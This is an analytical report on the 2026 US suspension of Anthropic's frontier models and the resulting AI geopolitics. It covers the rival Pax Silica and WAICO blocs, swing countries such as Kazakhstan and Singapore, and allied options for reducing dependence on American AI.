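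Kessler was franker with Congress. When a member asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew the Bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models. By then, Anthropic had promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, dedicated staff and a large amount of computing power. Developers can still legally refuse a review, but since June 2026 they have had good reason to fear that the government would respond by restricting their models.

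### What users lost

Fable 5 had been available for only three days, although Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Few customers could have built much on it, and they could switch back to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's the same evening. Cyber defenders had more to lose because they had no equal substitute for Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds software flaws better than any other model. In an open letter quoted by IAPP, the signatories complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

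Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. A provider that withdraws a service on its government's orders is obeying the law, and a customer abroad can do little about it.

The damage would have been much greater a year after release, when hospitals, banks and ministries might have built Fable 5 into their daily work. The episode showed little of what Keohane and Nye call sensitivity, the immediate harm from a disruption. Vulnerability, the harm that remains after countries try to adapt, was harder to judge from such a short interruption, but the best closed substitutes were also American, and the strongest open-weight ones were mostly Chinese.

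### How other governments and developers responded

The order came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of large wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed that the United States recognised frontier models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access like a light, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

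Allied leaders objected to their dependence on American models, but their first priority was to regain access. Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes his talks with other leaders and technology executives about providing access through trusted partners. The British government asked Washington for an exemption.

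Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies. The facts support him, since the order led Anthropic to cut off Americans as well, and there is no sign that Washington asked an allied government for anything in return for lifting it. The order therefore fails the first test of a sphere of influence, which requires a supplier to change a client's choices. But losing a model harms a customer just as much when the supplier's government was targeting someone else. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, contrasts the order with the administration's policy of persuading other countries to adopt the whole American AI stack.

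Foreign developers saw a chance to win customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, describe three announcements:

- On 13 June Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2. It published the weights under a licence with few restrictions and promoted the model as one that any company could run on its own hardware, in any country.
- A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen.
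- Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

Graylin and Rosenwasser regard all three as responses to the American order. The order can have influenced only their timing and advertising, because a competitive model can't be trained overnight. Chinese models were already gaining users well before June. By Graylin and Rosenwasser's figures, Chinese open-weight models processed under 2% of the text on the model service OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61% of the text handled by its leading models in 2026. The order gave Chinese developers a strong new argument for their models, but it is too early to say that it caused the growth. Rio wanted a model of its own but started from a Chinese one, which shows how hard it was to avoid relying on either the United States or China.

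### Whether Washington can shut out foreigners alone

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has argued that a ban on foreigners alone is hard to carry out. If he is right, Washington can cut its allies off from a model only by cutting Americans off too, which makes the threat more damaging to the United States and less believable. Martin has also warned about American leverage over the whole AI stack. The two views are compatible because chips are shipped from the United States or its allies' factories to particular buyers, so the government can refuse one country and supply its neighbour.

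Anthropic's shutdown is good evidence that excluding foreigners is difficult in practice, at least at short notice. Millions of people had signed up without proving their nationality. Blocking everyone outside the United States would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the country, such as a French tourist in New York. A lasting ban would also have disrupted American AI companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate this when they say it would lock out most of the laboratories' own engineers. They rely on the share of staff born abroad, up to 70%, but many of those people are citizens or permanent residents and would keep their access. Losing even a tenth of its researchers would still be a serious problem for a company.

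The exemptions of 26 June avoided the difficulty by basing access on a list of employers instead of nationality. A French engineer at an American bank on the list could use Mythos 5, but an American whose employer was not on the list could not. This was easy to enforce because Mythos 5 had never been open to the public, so Anthropic already knew every organisation that used it and only had to restore the approved accounts.

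Lutnick did not try anything similar with Fable 5. American officials had indicated that any relaxation was more likely to apply to everyone than to favoured allies, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, and the relaxation did apply to everyone. The episode therefore shows that the United States can selectively exclude foreigners from a model with a few hundred known customers, but not whether it could do so with a mass-market product.

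With more time, a developer could probably manage that too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* already advises companies to consider whether they need checks on users' nationality. Some users would evade such checks, as Anthropic's complaint about Chinese developers' fraudulent accounts suggests. But a British hospital or a German ministry would not lie about its identity to get a better model. A ban on foreigners would probably work better against law-abiding institutions in allied countries than against the adversaries it was meant to stop.

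The US government may be able to limit foreign access without another formal order. After Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on 30 June, no export rule prevented Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 to its international partners, but the company was still coordinating with the government over when they could have it. The law firm CMS cites a Reuters report that American restrictions kept many large British banks waiting for Mythos while American institutions had access. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not offered its next version, Mythos 5.1, to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested earlier models before their release. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) says that British officials suspected the US government was involved in such decisions, but nobody has published proof.

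Delaying a new model is also much easier than withdrawing one already in use. The staged release of GPT-5.6 interrupted nobody's work, and most customers waited 13 days. If officials and developers privately agreed to delay foreign institutions' access for six months, those institutions would have no order to challenge in court and might not know who had made the decision.

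## July to December 2026: two AI blocs and the countries between them

On 25 June 2026, while an American order still barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 35 countries signed a joint statement in Washington endorsing "trusted partnership" in AI. Several of them already belonged to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, and others were joining it. Three weeks later, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. The State Department has since objected to countries joining both, but several governments still hope to benefit from both powers.

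### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs, brought together representatives of Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. Most of these countries supply something that American AI companies would struggle to replace, such as Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory, or Emirati money and energy. Taiwan, which makes nearly all the leading AI chips, attended only as a guest, along with Canada, the EU and the OECD.

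The coalition soon grew beyond these suppliers. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members in June, counting the United States and the EU. Argentina, India, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and Qatar were among the newer members. The EU joined on the day of the June meeting (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August, 25 countries were participating, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*.

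Members sign a declaration of shared aims, not a treaty. In the copy published by the Lithuanian government, they agree that economic security requires "reducing excessive dependencies" and finding suppliers "committed to fair market practices". They also promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This promise doesn't commit any member to supplying a particular number of chips or specify who counts as trusted.

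The Carnegie Endowment described Pax Silica in March 2026 as the front end of the American effort to export the AI stack and contain Chinese technology. Carnegie saw a reversal for India, which Biden's Diffusion Rule had put in the middle group of countries, with capped chip imports. Pax Silica offered India the whole stack, so far with no licensing requirement.

Pax Silica does not exempt its members from American export law. Singapore took part in the launch, but the American chip rule of November 2026 imposed the same licence requirement on Singaporean companies as on Indonesian ones, although Indonesia had joined WAICO.

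In June, 35 countries signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which was published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and is usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. It is separate from the Pax Silica declaration and has more signatories. The signatories express a desire for an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. They also want AI to rest on trusted collaboration over minerals, energy, computing power and chip manufacturing. The statement suits the Trump administration, which opposes working with international governing bodies on rules for AI. But a senior State Department official saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with partners on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

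### WAICO

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the WAICO treaty for China on 16 July, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in the audience (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries (regional breakdown in The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Six of the founders are former Soviet states (RCC, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37 (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

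Countries that sign the treaty must also ratify it. The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications (Magliveras, 2026), which lets WAICO start work early, though possibly with very few full members.

The treaty covers only civilian AI. WAICO is supposed to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, train officials and engineers, encourage open-source development, and align members' strategies, rules and technical standards. Any state can apply, and joining does not require giving up American technology.

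A Council of all the members takes the decisions. At least two thirds of them must be present, and they must first try to agree by consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide. If all 29 founders ratified and nobody else did, the numbers would be:

- two thirds of 29 = 19.3, so at least 20 members must attend
- two thirds of 20 = 13.3, so 14 votes would carry a decision

Magliveras puts the second figure at 13, which is just under two thirds. He also warns that if WAICO started with three members, two could hold a meeting and one vote could decide it. That could happen only if the other member abstained. With all 37 signatories as members, 25 would have to attend and 17 votes would be enough.

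China has no veto under these rules, so in principle the other members could outvote it. Its influence would come from hosting the headquarters, supplying much of the technology and perhaps paying for projects. Members pay annual dues under the system used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten contribution classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also accept money from governments, companies and individuals, provided the money does not distort WAICO's aims. A Chinese company could therefore finance much of the organisation's work if the other members agreed.

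President Xi Jinping announced China's own contribution the day after the signing. According to *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), over five years China will provide 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars, let 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system, and develop AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The offer is modest. If the training places all went to the 36 other signatories, each would get about 28 a year. But Xi offered them to developing countries in general, so a government need not join WAICO to benefit. China has also promised easier terms for technology exports specifically to members, which its commerce ministry mentioned in October.

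Veronika Blablová, in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO so far mostly brings together things China already does country by country. She expects Chinese standards to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through WAICO's documents. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, considers WAICO's offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations, because developing countries cannot afford the best American models and distrust institutions they did not help to build. She wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before concluding that WAICO was gaining ground. The eight countries that signed afterwards don't quite meet that condition. Vietnam and Georgia have close economic ties to the West, but no large rich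 democracy has signed.

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) are more worried in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. Chinese rules govern what data developers may use, what their models may write and what reviews they must pass before release. If other countries adopted similar rules, Chinese developers would already comply, while American ones would face extra costs and political dilemmas. Wong and Fedasiuk therefore want Washington to take part in international talks on AI rules instead of leaving them to Beijing. The danger is plausible, but WAICO has yet to produce a standard, and its members could still reject one that made American models harder to use.

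### How the two groupings compare

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | political declaration | treaty, in force after three ratifications |
| Membership | 25 participating countries by August 2026 | 29 founders and eight more signatories by the end of July 2026 |
| Who can join | countries that Washington trusts | any state, with the Council's approval |
| Obligations | a general aim to rely less on unreliable suppliers | annual dues |
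| Benefits | a promise to try to provide the full AI stack; partnerships with American companies | training, help in finding suppliers, a vote on standards |
| Money | mostly from companies and national agencies, project by project | dues, approved donations and fees for services |
| Enforcement | Washington can stop treating a member as trusted, and can refuse chip licences under its own law | no penalty for buying from the United States |
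| Departure | no cost in the declaration itself | one year's notice and payment of any dues owed |

WAICO has the more formal structure, but Pax Silica includes the countries that make the parts of the supply chain that are hardest to replace. Neither founding text gives its sponsor much power over other members. The American government's power comes from export controls, which predate Pax Silica and which it can use against both members and non-members. China has no comparable control over AI supply, but countries that depend on it for trade or loans have other reasons to avoid antagonizing it.

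### The draft letter to the 35 signatories

In August 2026 the State Department drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not join both the American and the Chinese initiatives. That demand would have gone well beyond the statement, which is worded as a set of shared desires. There is no public confirmation that the department sent the letter.

The department said much the same openly in October. It told the Associated Press that Washington could not trust a Pax Silica partner that was "substantively engaging" in projects promoting a rival vision of "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI, according to Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026). The Chinese embassy replied that the two countries should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other.

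The word "substantively" would let Washington tolerate a Pax Silica member that had signed the WAICO treaty but did little with it, and object only if the member adopted WAICO's standards or bought Chinese systems through it. The department has published no list of forbidden activities and no deadline for leaving WAICO. As of early December, there were no reports that it had removed Kazakhstan from Pax Silica or refused anyone chips because of WAICO.

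Washington would also lose something by carrying out the threat. Kazakhstan has minerals that the coalition wants, and its purchases would benefit Nvidia. Expelling it would leave China as the more dependable partner in a country where China is already a large investor. But if Washington does nothing, other members will have less reason to take the October statement seriously.

### What four countries get from each side

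| Country | Grouping | From the American side | From the Chinese side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | both | an investment agreement involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data centre valley" | a record $2.8 billion of direct investment in 2025; a vote in WAICO |
| Indonesia | WAICO | some cloud investment; access to advanced chips under licence | a vote in WAICO; investment in nickel processing |
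| Singapore | Pax Silica, and considering WAICO | investment by AI companies, including a new Anthropic office | Alibaba's Qwen as a base for a national model; self-driving technology for logistics |
| Saudi Arabia | not on the June list of Pax Silica members | licences for up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | an open model for Humain's platform; AI clinics; a Huawei cloud in Riyadh |

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and to Shanghai in July to sign the WAICO treaty. Kazakhstan can offer both powers critical minerals and cheap electricity. The two investment figures are hard to compare, because the Nvidia agreement sets a ceiling on future spending, while the Chinese total is what companies invested across the whole economy in one year. Still, Kazakhstan could evidently lose a lot by falling out with either power. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh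 diplomat, called its position "very precarious" in the Associated Press report. American export controls had already held up the Nvidia chips for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, so it had good reason to want closer ties with Washington. But China is its neighbour, so Kazakhstan would still have to deal with Beijing if it chose American AI.

Indonesia has made less progress with the United States. It has large reserves of nickel and copper, and Chinese companies dominate its nickel refining. Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of its National Economic Council, told reporters that Indonesia should be able to belong to both groupings and "choose the best system", according to AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), a fuller copy of the same Associated Press report. The November rule makes it easier for American cloud companies than for Indonesian ones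 to bring in Nvidia's best chips, so the easiest way for Indonesia to get American computing power is to rent it from an American operator, which gives Indonesia less control.

Of the four, Singapore has the most established place in the American supply chain. It is also the best known for diverted chips, because several smuggling investigations have involved companies there. *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good*, an article from China's Gansu provincial government, says Chinese self-driving technology is improving Singapore's logistics industry, but gives little detail. The use of Qwen by AI Singapore, the national research programme, is better documented. Most ASEAN members have signed, so joining WAICO would give Singapore a say in any standards its neighbours adopt. That is probably worth more to Singapore than China's training places.

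Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, has a supply agreement with Nvidia, but the platform it introduced in September 2026 runs on a Chinese open model. The US government has been trying to sell American chips and models together, but Humain has taken the chips and chosen a cheaper Chinese model. Either the unpublished conditions on Humain's chip licences do not ban Chinese models, or the US government has not enforced that ban.

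### Whether these countries are in a sphere of influence

A country is in a supplier's sphere of influence only if the supplier can change the country's choices, would be expensive to replace, and keeps its rival out. Membership of Pax Silica or WAICO does not establish any of these conditions.

There is little evidence so far that either grouping has changed a government's choices. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO treaty despite having just joined Pax Silica. Singapore may be hesitating over WAICO because of American pressure, or because it is waiting to see whether the organisation does anything useful. Washington has had more success by controlling chips. G42 in the UAE removed Chinese equipment to protect its access to them, and Humain had to accept American security and reporting requirements. Blablová suggests that WAICO could build a group of countries that support Beijing's positions at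 the United Nations. A change in how members vote there after joining would be evidence of Chinese influence, but many of the founders agreed with China about AI before WAICO existed.

These countries would find it much harder to replace American chips than Chinese models. Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China, so neither Saudi Arabia nor Kazakhstan has a second supplier for a very large data centre. Humain could switch from its Chinese model to another open one with some engineering work. Kazakhstan's reliance on Chinese trade and investment would be much more expensive to undo, but it gives China influence over the economy generally, and it began long before WAICO.

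Neither the United States nor China has kept the other out of the four countries. All four use or want technology from both, so none is in an American or a Chinese sphere for AI as a whole. Saudi Arabia comes closest to being in an American one, but only for advanced chips. It depends on the United States for them, has accepted American conditions to get them and has no comparable Chinese supply. China's own chip shortage explains that gap at least as well as American pressure does.

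### Whether the choice is narrowing

Experts cited by the Associated Press think countries may soon have to choose between the two groupings. The State Department's October statement and the new chip rules support this view. Since November, a Kazakh or Indonesian data centre with restricted American chips has needed a licence to rent significant computing power to a Chinese company. It can run a Chinese model for local customers, but it can't freely serve both American and Chinese developers. China's draft export controls could add pressure to side with China if Beijing gives WAICO members better access to restricted technology.

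Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sees more opportunity for countries in the middle, which he calls "swing countries". He argues that Beijing has to court them because it is trying to build an alternative coalition, while Washington already has a strong network of allies. A country that both sides want can ask for more investment or better terms. Johanna Costigan argues in DigiChina's collection that because most countries have no frontier AI developer, their leaders are likely to take an offer of inclusion seriously even if they doubt China's promises.

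Each argument is right about different layers. Competition helps a country most where it can credibly buy from either side, as it can with models, ordinary cloud services and telecoms equipment. Saudi Arabia can use a free Chinese model to argue for a lower price from an American developer, but it can't use Huawei to get more chips from Washington, because both governments know that Huawei could not fill the order. Kazakhstan can offer minerals and electricity in exchange for chips, but that doesn't give it another supplier.

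If Washington insisted on a choice, many governments would probably give up WAICO before they gave up Nvidia chips. WAICO's benefits are small so far, and several are available to non-members. But leaving it would not remove Chinese models from their computers or Chinese equipment from their telephone networks. To exclude China from those markets, the United States would have to offer substitutes that poorer countries could afford, or refuse chips to countries that use Chinese models. The second policy would be cheaper for Washington but would give its customers a stronger reason to buy from Huawei as soon as it could supply them.

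The balance could therefore change if China begins to export AI chips in large numbers. Countries would have a second supplier and more bargaining power, but Washington would have more reason to demand exclusive relationships, since it could no longer rely on China's shortage to keep Huawei out. In CEIAS's collection, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, writes that Chinese developers that give their models away earn little from them and may lack the money to keep supplying better ones. A country that relied on Chinese models staying free would be taking a risk.

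Singapore's decision on WAICO would be harder for Washington to handle than Kazakhstan's, because Singapore helped to launch Pax Silica and matters far more to the American technology industry. If Singapore joins, the State Department will have to penalise a founding partner or accept that a trusted country can belong to both groups.

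## What allied countries can do about their dependence

Japan and the Netherlands had restricted their companies' sales to China at Washington's request, yet their citizens lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 along with everyone else. To be better prepared next time, an ally can negotiate guaranteed access to American models, run models on hardware at home, keep an open-weight model as a fallback, pool its capability with other states, or hold a chokepoint of its own.

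| Option | Cost | Time | Protects against | Leaves the ally exposed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | little money, but concessions on trade, investment or Chinese suppliers | months | a hasty or careless cut-off | a deliberate decision to break the promise |
| Domestic hardware | tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | months to two years | a foreign cloud operator pulling out | loss of closed models; refusal of new chips |
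| Open-weight fallback | free weights, a few million dollars to adapt them, and the hardware above | days with preparation, months without | loss of a closed model | a gap in quality; refusal of new chips |
| Pooled capability | billions for shared data centres, about $500 billion for a frontier model | two years for data centres, four or more for the model | loss of American models, if the project succeeds | refusal of chips during construction |
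| A chokepoint | billions, over decades | ten years or more, unless the country already has one | pressure from a government that needs the product | cut-offs that hit every country at once |

The costs of domestic hardware and adapted models are Woodward and Rogoyski's own orders of magnitude, and most of the times are rough estimates.

### What each option buys

Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to seek standing assurances like those governments negotiate for energy and defence supplies: published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if access fails. A company's promise offers little protection by itself. Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos for institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the order stopped it, according to Winter-Levy (2026) in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. Governments also break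 promises. Washington reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in December 2025 over food standards, according to Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) in *The AI Divide*. Still, a duty to consult allies is worth having because it demands little and would at least have brought diplomats into the decision on the June order, which the Commerce Department issued without a review by other agencies.

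Domestic hardware and an open-weight fallback are of little use without each other. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3–5 billion, or about $40,000 per processor, so $200 million would buy roughly 5,000. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for running Kimi K3, so 5,000 could run up to 78 copies of the model. That is probably enough for ministries, hospitals and emergency services, but far too little for every business in a large country.

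Winter-Levy and Leicht's claim that countries can't stockpile AI capabilities is true of closed models but not of downloaded weights. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing weights at home and regularly testing the switch to them. They also want critical users to have two other suppliers, preferably in different producer countries. Since the only producer countries are the United States and China, an ally that followed this advice would send government work to a Chinese online service. An American closed model backed up by stored weights is more realistic.

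The fallback needs to be better for some kinds of work than for others. ORF Middle East, a think tank, considers Chinese open models already sufficient for most business uses. In cyber defence, the best American models were still well ahead of Kimi K3 in July, so a national cyber agency would lose much more than a tax office by switching to the fallback.

The fallback also has a political weakness. In July 2026 there were reports that the US government might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. A group representing 179 founders and companies objected, as did Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others in a joint statement. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that an ally's main supplier and its fallback could both be under the same government's authority.

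Winter-Levy considers chokepoints valuable in almost every technological future, but the record so far is less encouraging. ASML's monopoly did not spare the Dutch government from American pressure to restrict exports, and there is no public sign that the Netherlands got better access to AI models in return. South Korea's strong position in high-bandwidth memory did not keep Fable 5 available there either. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* adds that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers look for another supplier. A chokepoint probably works best as an unspoken reason for Washington not to single out the country that holds it.

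### The precedent of GPS and Galileo

Allies have faced this problem before, with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until May 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. The European Union approved its own system, Galileo, in 2002 despite the Pentagon's objections, and began offering services in December 2016. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a capability that everyone depends on but one state controls "generates duplication even among friends", because that state's assurances are never fully credible.

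European governments also wanted the contracts and the jobs, so distrust doesn't explain all of it. But if Woodward and Rogoyski are right about assurances, their advice to negotiate some is weaker. The two positions are consistent only if an ally treats assurances as a way to make cut-offs rarer and builds a fallback anyway.

The alliance between the US and Europe survived Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. In 2004 the two sides agreed to make Galileo and GPS signals compatible, and an ordinary phone now uses both. Britain helped pay for Galileo but lost access to its secure government signal when it left the EU. Countries that pool a system to protect themselves against outsiders still depend on each other for access to it.

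The comparison between satellite navigation and AI fails in several ways. The requirements for navigation were fairly stable, so a system that was good enough in 2016 is still useful. The cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Four more years at that rate would multiply it by 150 (3.5⁴), though they think growth may be slowing. European companies could also build the satellites themselves, whereas an allied frontier model would need American chips.

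On the other hand, dependence on a closed AI model is worse than dependence on GPS. The model's provider can see who is using it and refuse one ministry while serving another, whereas a GPS satellite broadcasts to everyone below it. Allies therefore have a stronger reason to build an alternative than they had with GPS in 2000. An alternative is also cheaper now, because they can download most of it for free in the form of open-weight models.

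### What allies have tried

France has the best-known national champion, Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models. Winter-Levy and Leicht see no sign that the gap between Mistral and the frontier is closing, and large companies and security agencies will prefer the best model while they can get it. Mistral has also started hosting other developers' models and selling computing power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that this business relies heavily on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft's money and customers. Mistral gives France a European fallback, but France is still just as vulnerable to being denied chips.

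The European Union is slowly buying computing power. In February 2025 it announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large data centres that it calls AI gigafactories. The tender for up to seven of them opened only on 30 July 2026. It offers up to €10 billion of public money, and the Commission hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors. The first sites should open around mid-2028. If each has roughly 100,000 processors, as originally planned, seven would have about 700,000, not many more than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski count at Colossus 2 today. Electricity for the sites will also cost about twice the American price.

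The Commission's other main measure is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which it proposed in June 2026 but which has not yet been adopted. The act would have public bodies consider criteria besides price when they buy cloud and AI services. This could help European companies at little public cost if it changed many purchases, but Brookings doubts that the draft would.

Japan and South Korea have treated Chinese models differently. The Japanese government warned its ministries about DeepSeek's online service in early 2025, but Japanese companies build freely on downloaded Chinese weights. ELYZA, part of the telecoms group KDDI, based a reasoning model on Alibaba's Qwen that year. South Korea pays competing groups of companies to develop their own models. In January 2026 it dropped the group led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, whose model contained a component from Qwen.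 The Korean approach costs more than the Japanese one, but it gives the country engineers who have trained large models from scratch. Japan's approach works well as long as Chinese developers keep publishing their weights.

Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2025 includes eight from South Korea, 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Four more Korean models from the first half of 2026 have since been added. These figures come from the Korean science ministry, and they don't measure the models' quality. Brookings judges that the Korean models don't match the best American and Chinese systems, but finds their number striking for a country with so much less to spend.

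Japan's more ambitious effort is Noetra, a company with 44 investors that is developing models for robots, factories and transport. It aims to have a first broad model around the 2028 financial year and one for robotics around 2030. Specialising in these areas is sensible because Japanese manufacturers have decades of factory data that American developers can't easily get. But Noetra plans to train on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, and the US government could stop their delivery.

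Canada has spread its efforts more widely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes a policy of domestic capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues, rather than one comprehensive AI law. In December 2024 the government promised its leading developer, Cohere, up to C$240 million for computing power in a new Canadian data centre that the American company CoreWeave would operate. Australia has concentrated on hosting foreign data centres and on minerals, which it agreed in October 2025 to develop with the United States. The United States needs those minerals, but Australia has not publicly obtained guaranteed access to AI models in return.

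Several of these countries would now cope better with losing access to a closed model than they would have in 2024, but none has become much less vulnerable to being denied chips.

### The case for relying on the United States

Many analysts think allies should accept the dependence and get as much as they can out of it. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, similarly argues that countries will fall behind mainly by failing to use available AI rather than by failing to build their own. A state has to balance control over its systems, access to the best capability, and consistency between its policies, and can't maximize all three. The paper recommends keeping a baseline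 of domestic computing power for health care, core administration and national security, and importing the rest.

The best argument for this position is that a cut-off does harm only while it lasts, whereas a country that insists on a national model a year behind the frontier is at a disadvantage all the time. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks. A neighbour that uses American models and keeps open weights in reserve would drop to roughly the same level during a cut-off and be ahead the rest of the time. On this reasoning, dependence with a tested fallback is better than a mediocre national model unless cut-offs become long or frequent.

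The argument depends on the fallback, which is harder to maintain when adoption is wide. The more hospitals and tax offices run on American models, the more systems a government would have to move in a hurry. Song and colleagues also advise governments to combine and advertise their national demand, because providers will give priority to countries that do. That might persuade a company, but in June Anthropic wanted to keep its foreign customers and the Commerce Department stopped it. The Institute published its paper five months before that order. It gets much of its money from the foundation of Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle, which is one of the largest American cloud companies.

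A bigger objection is that the threat of a cut-off can work without being carried out. A government whose public services depend on American models may give way on food standards or digital taxes to keep its access. Winter-Levy and Leicht, who take this objection seriously, think middle powers currently have little bargaining power because they have little influence over the companies that develop AI and could easily sell off useful assets or fail to build them. They prefer positions like that of ASML, whose customers need it continuously, to assets such as data, which a country can sell only once. They also advise against any strategy that rules out importing frontier AI.

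### The case for a coalition

Weak bargaining power is a reason for allied countries to act together. Brookings makes the fullest case for this, with modest aims. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share what needs scale, such as large training runs and data centres, but keep national control over how they use the results. They would concentrate on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways, ports and defence, where buyers care who controls the system and may refuse a Chinese supplier at any price. Competing on cost would be hopeless, since China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

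The proposal is most persuasive on the role of customers. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services. One percent of that would be €20 billion a year, twice all the public money in the gigafactory tender. Firm orders would let companies borrow to build. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had binding orders and one company responsible for delivery, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American providers.

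Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, but says existing European and national funds could supply only tens of billions. The politics may be even harder than the funding. *The Chances for a "Middle Powers" Strategic Alignment Don't Look Good* (Dye, 2026) argues that these countries lack the shared ideology to hold a deeper alliance together. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wrote in July that they have no coherent basis for alignment, according to the German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* The US government has an interest in that being true, but Europe's record of quarrelling over who hosts each project supports his view.

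A coalition could also aim for the frontier itself. Anton Leicht told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that an allied frontier model would cost something like $500 billion over four years and need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. He expects each six months of delay to add about $100 billion. The estimate is a guess, but a rough check supports its scale:

- 3 million chips × 2 kilowatts = 6 gigawatts
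- 6 gigawatts × $40 billion, Woodward and Rogoyski's price for a one-gigawatt data centre = $240 billion

Electricity, researchers and replacement chips could plausibly account for much of the rest. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could afford the project, which at $125 billion a year would cost less than 0.4% of their combined output. But planned public and private investment in gigafactories is about $35 billion, or 7% of what Leicht thinks they need.

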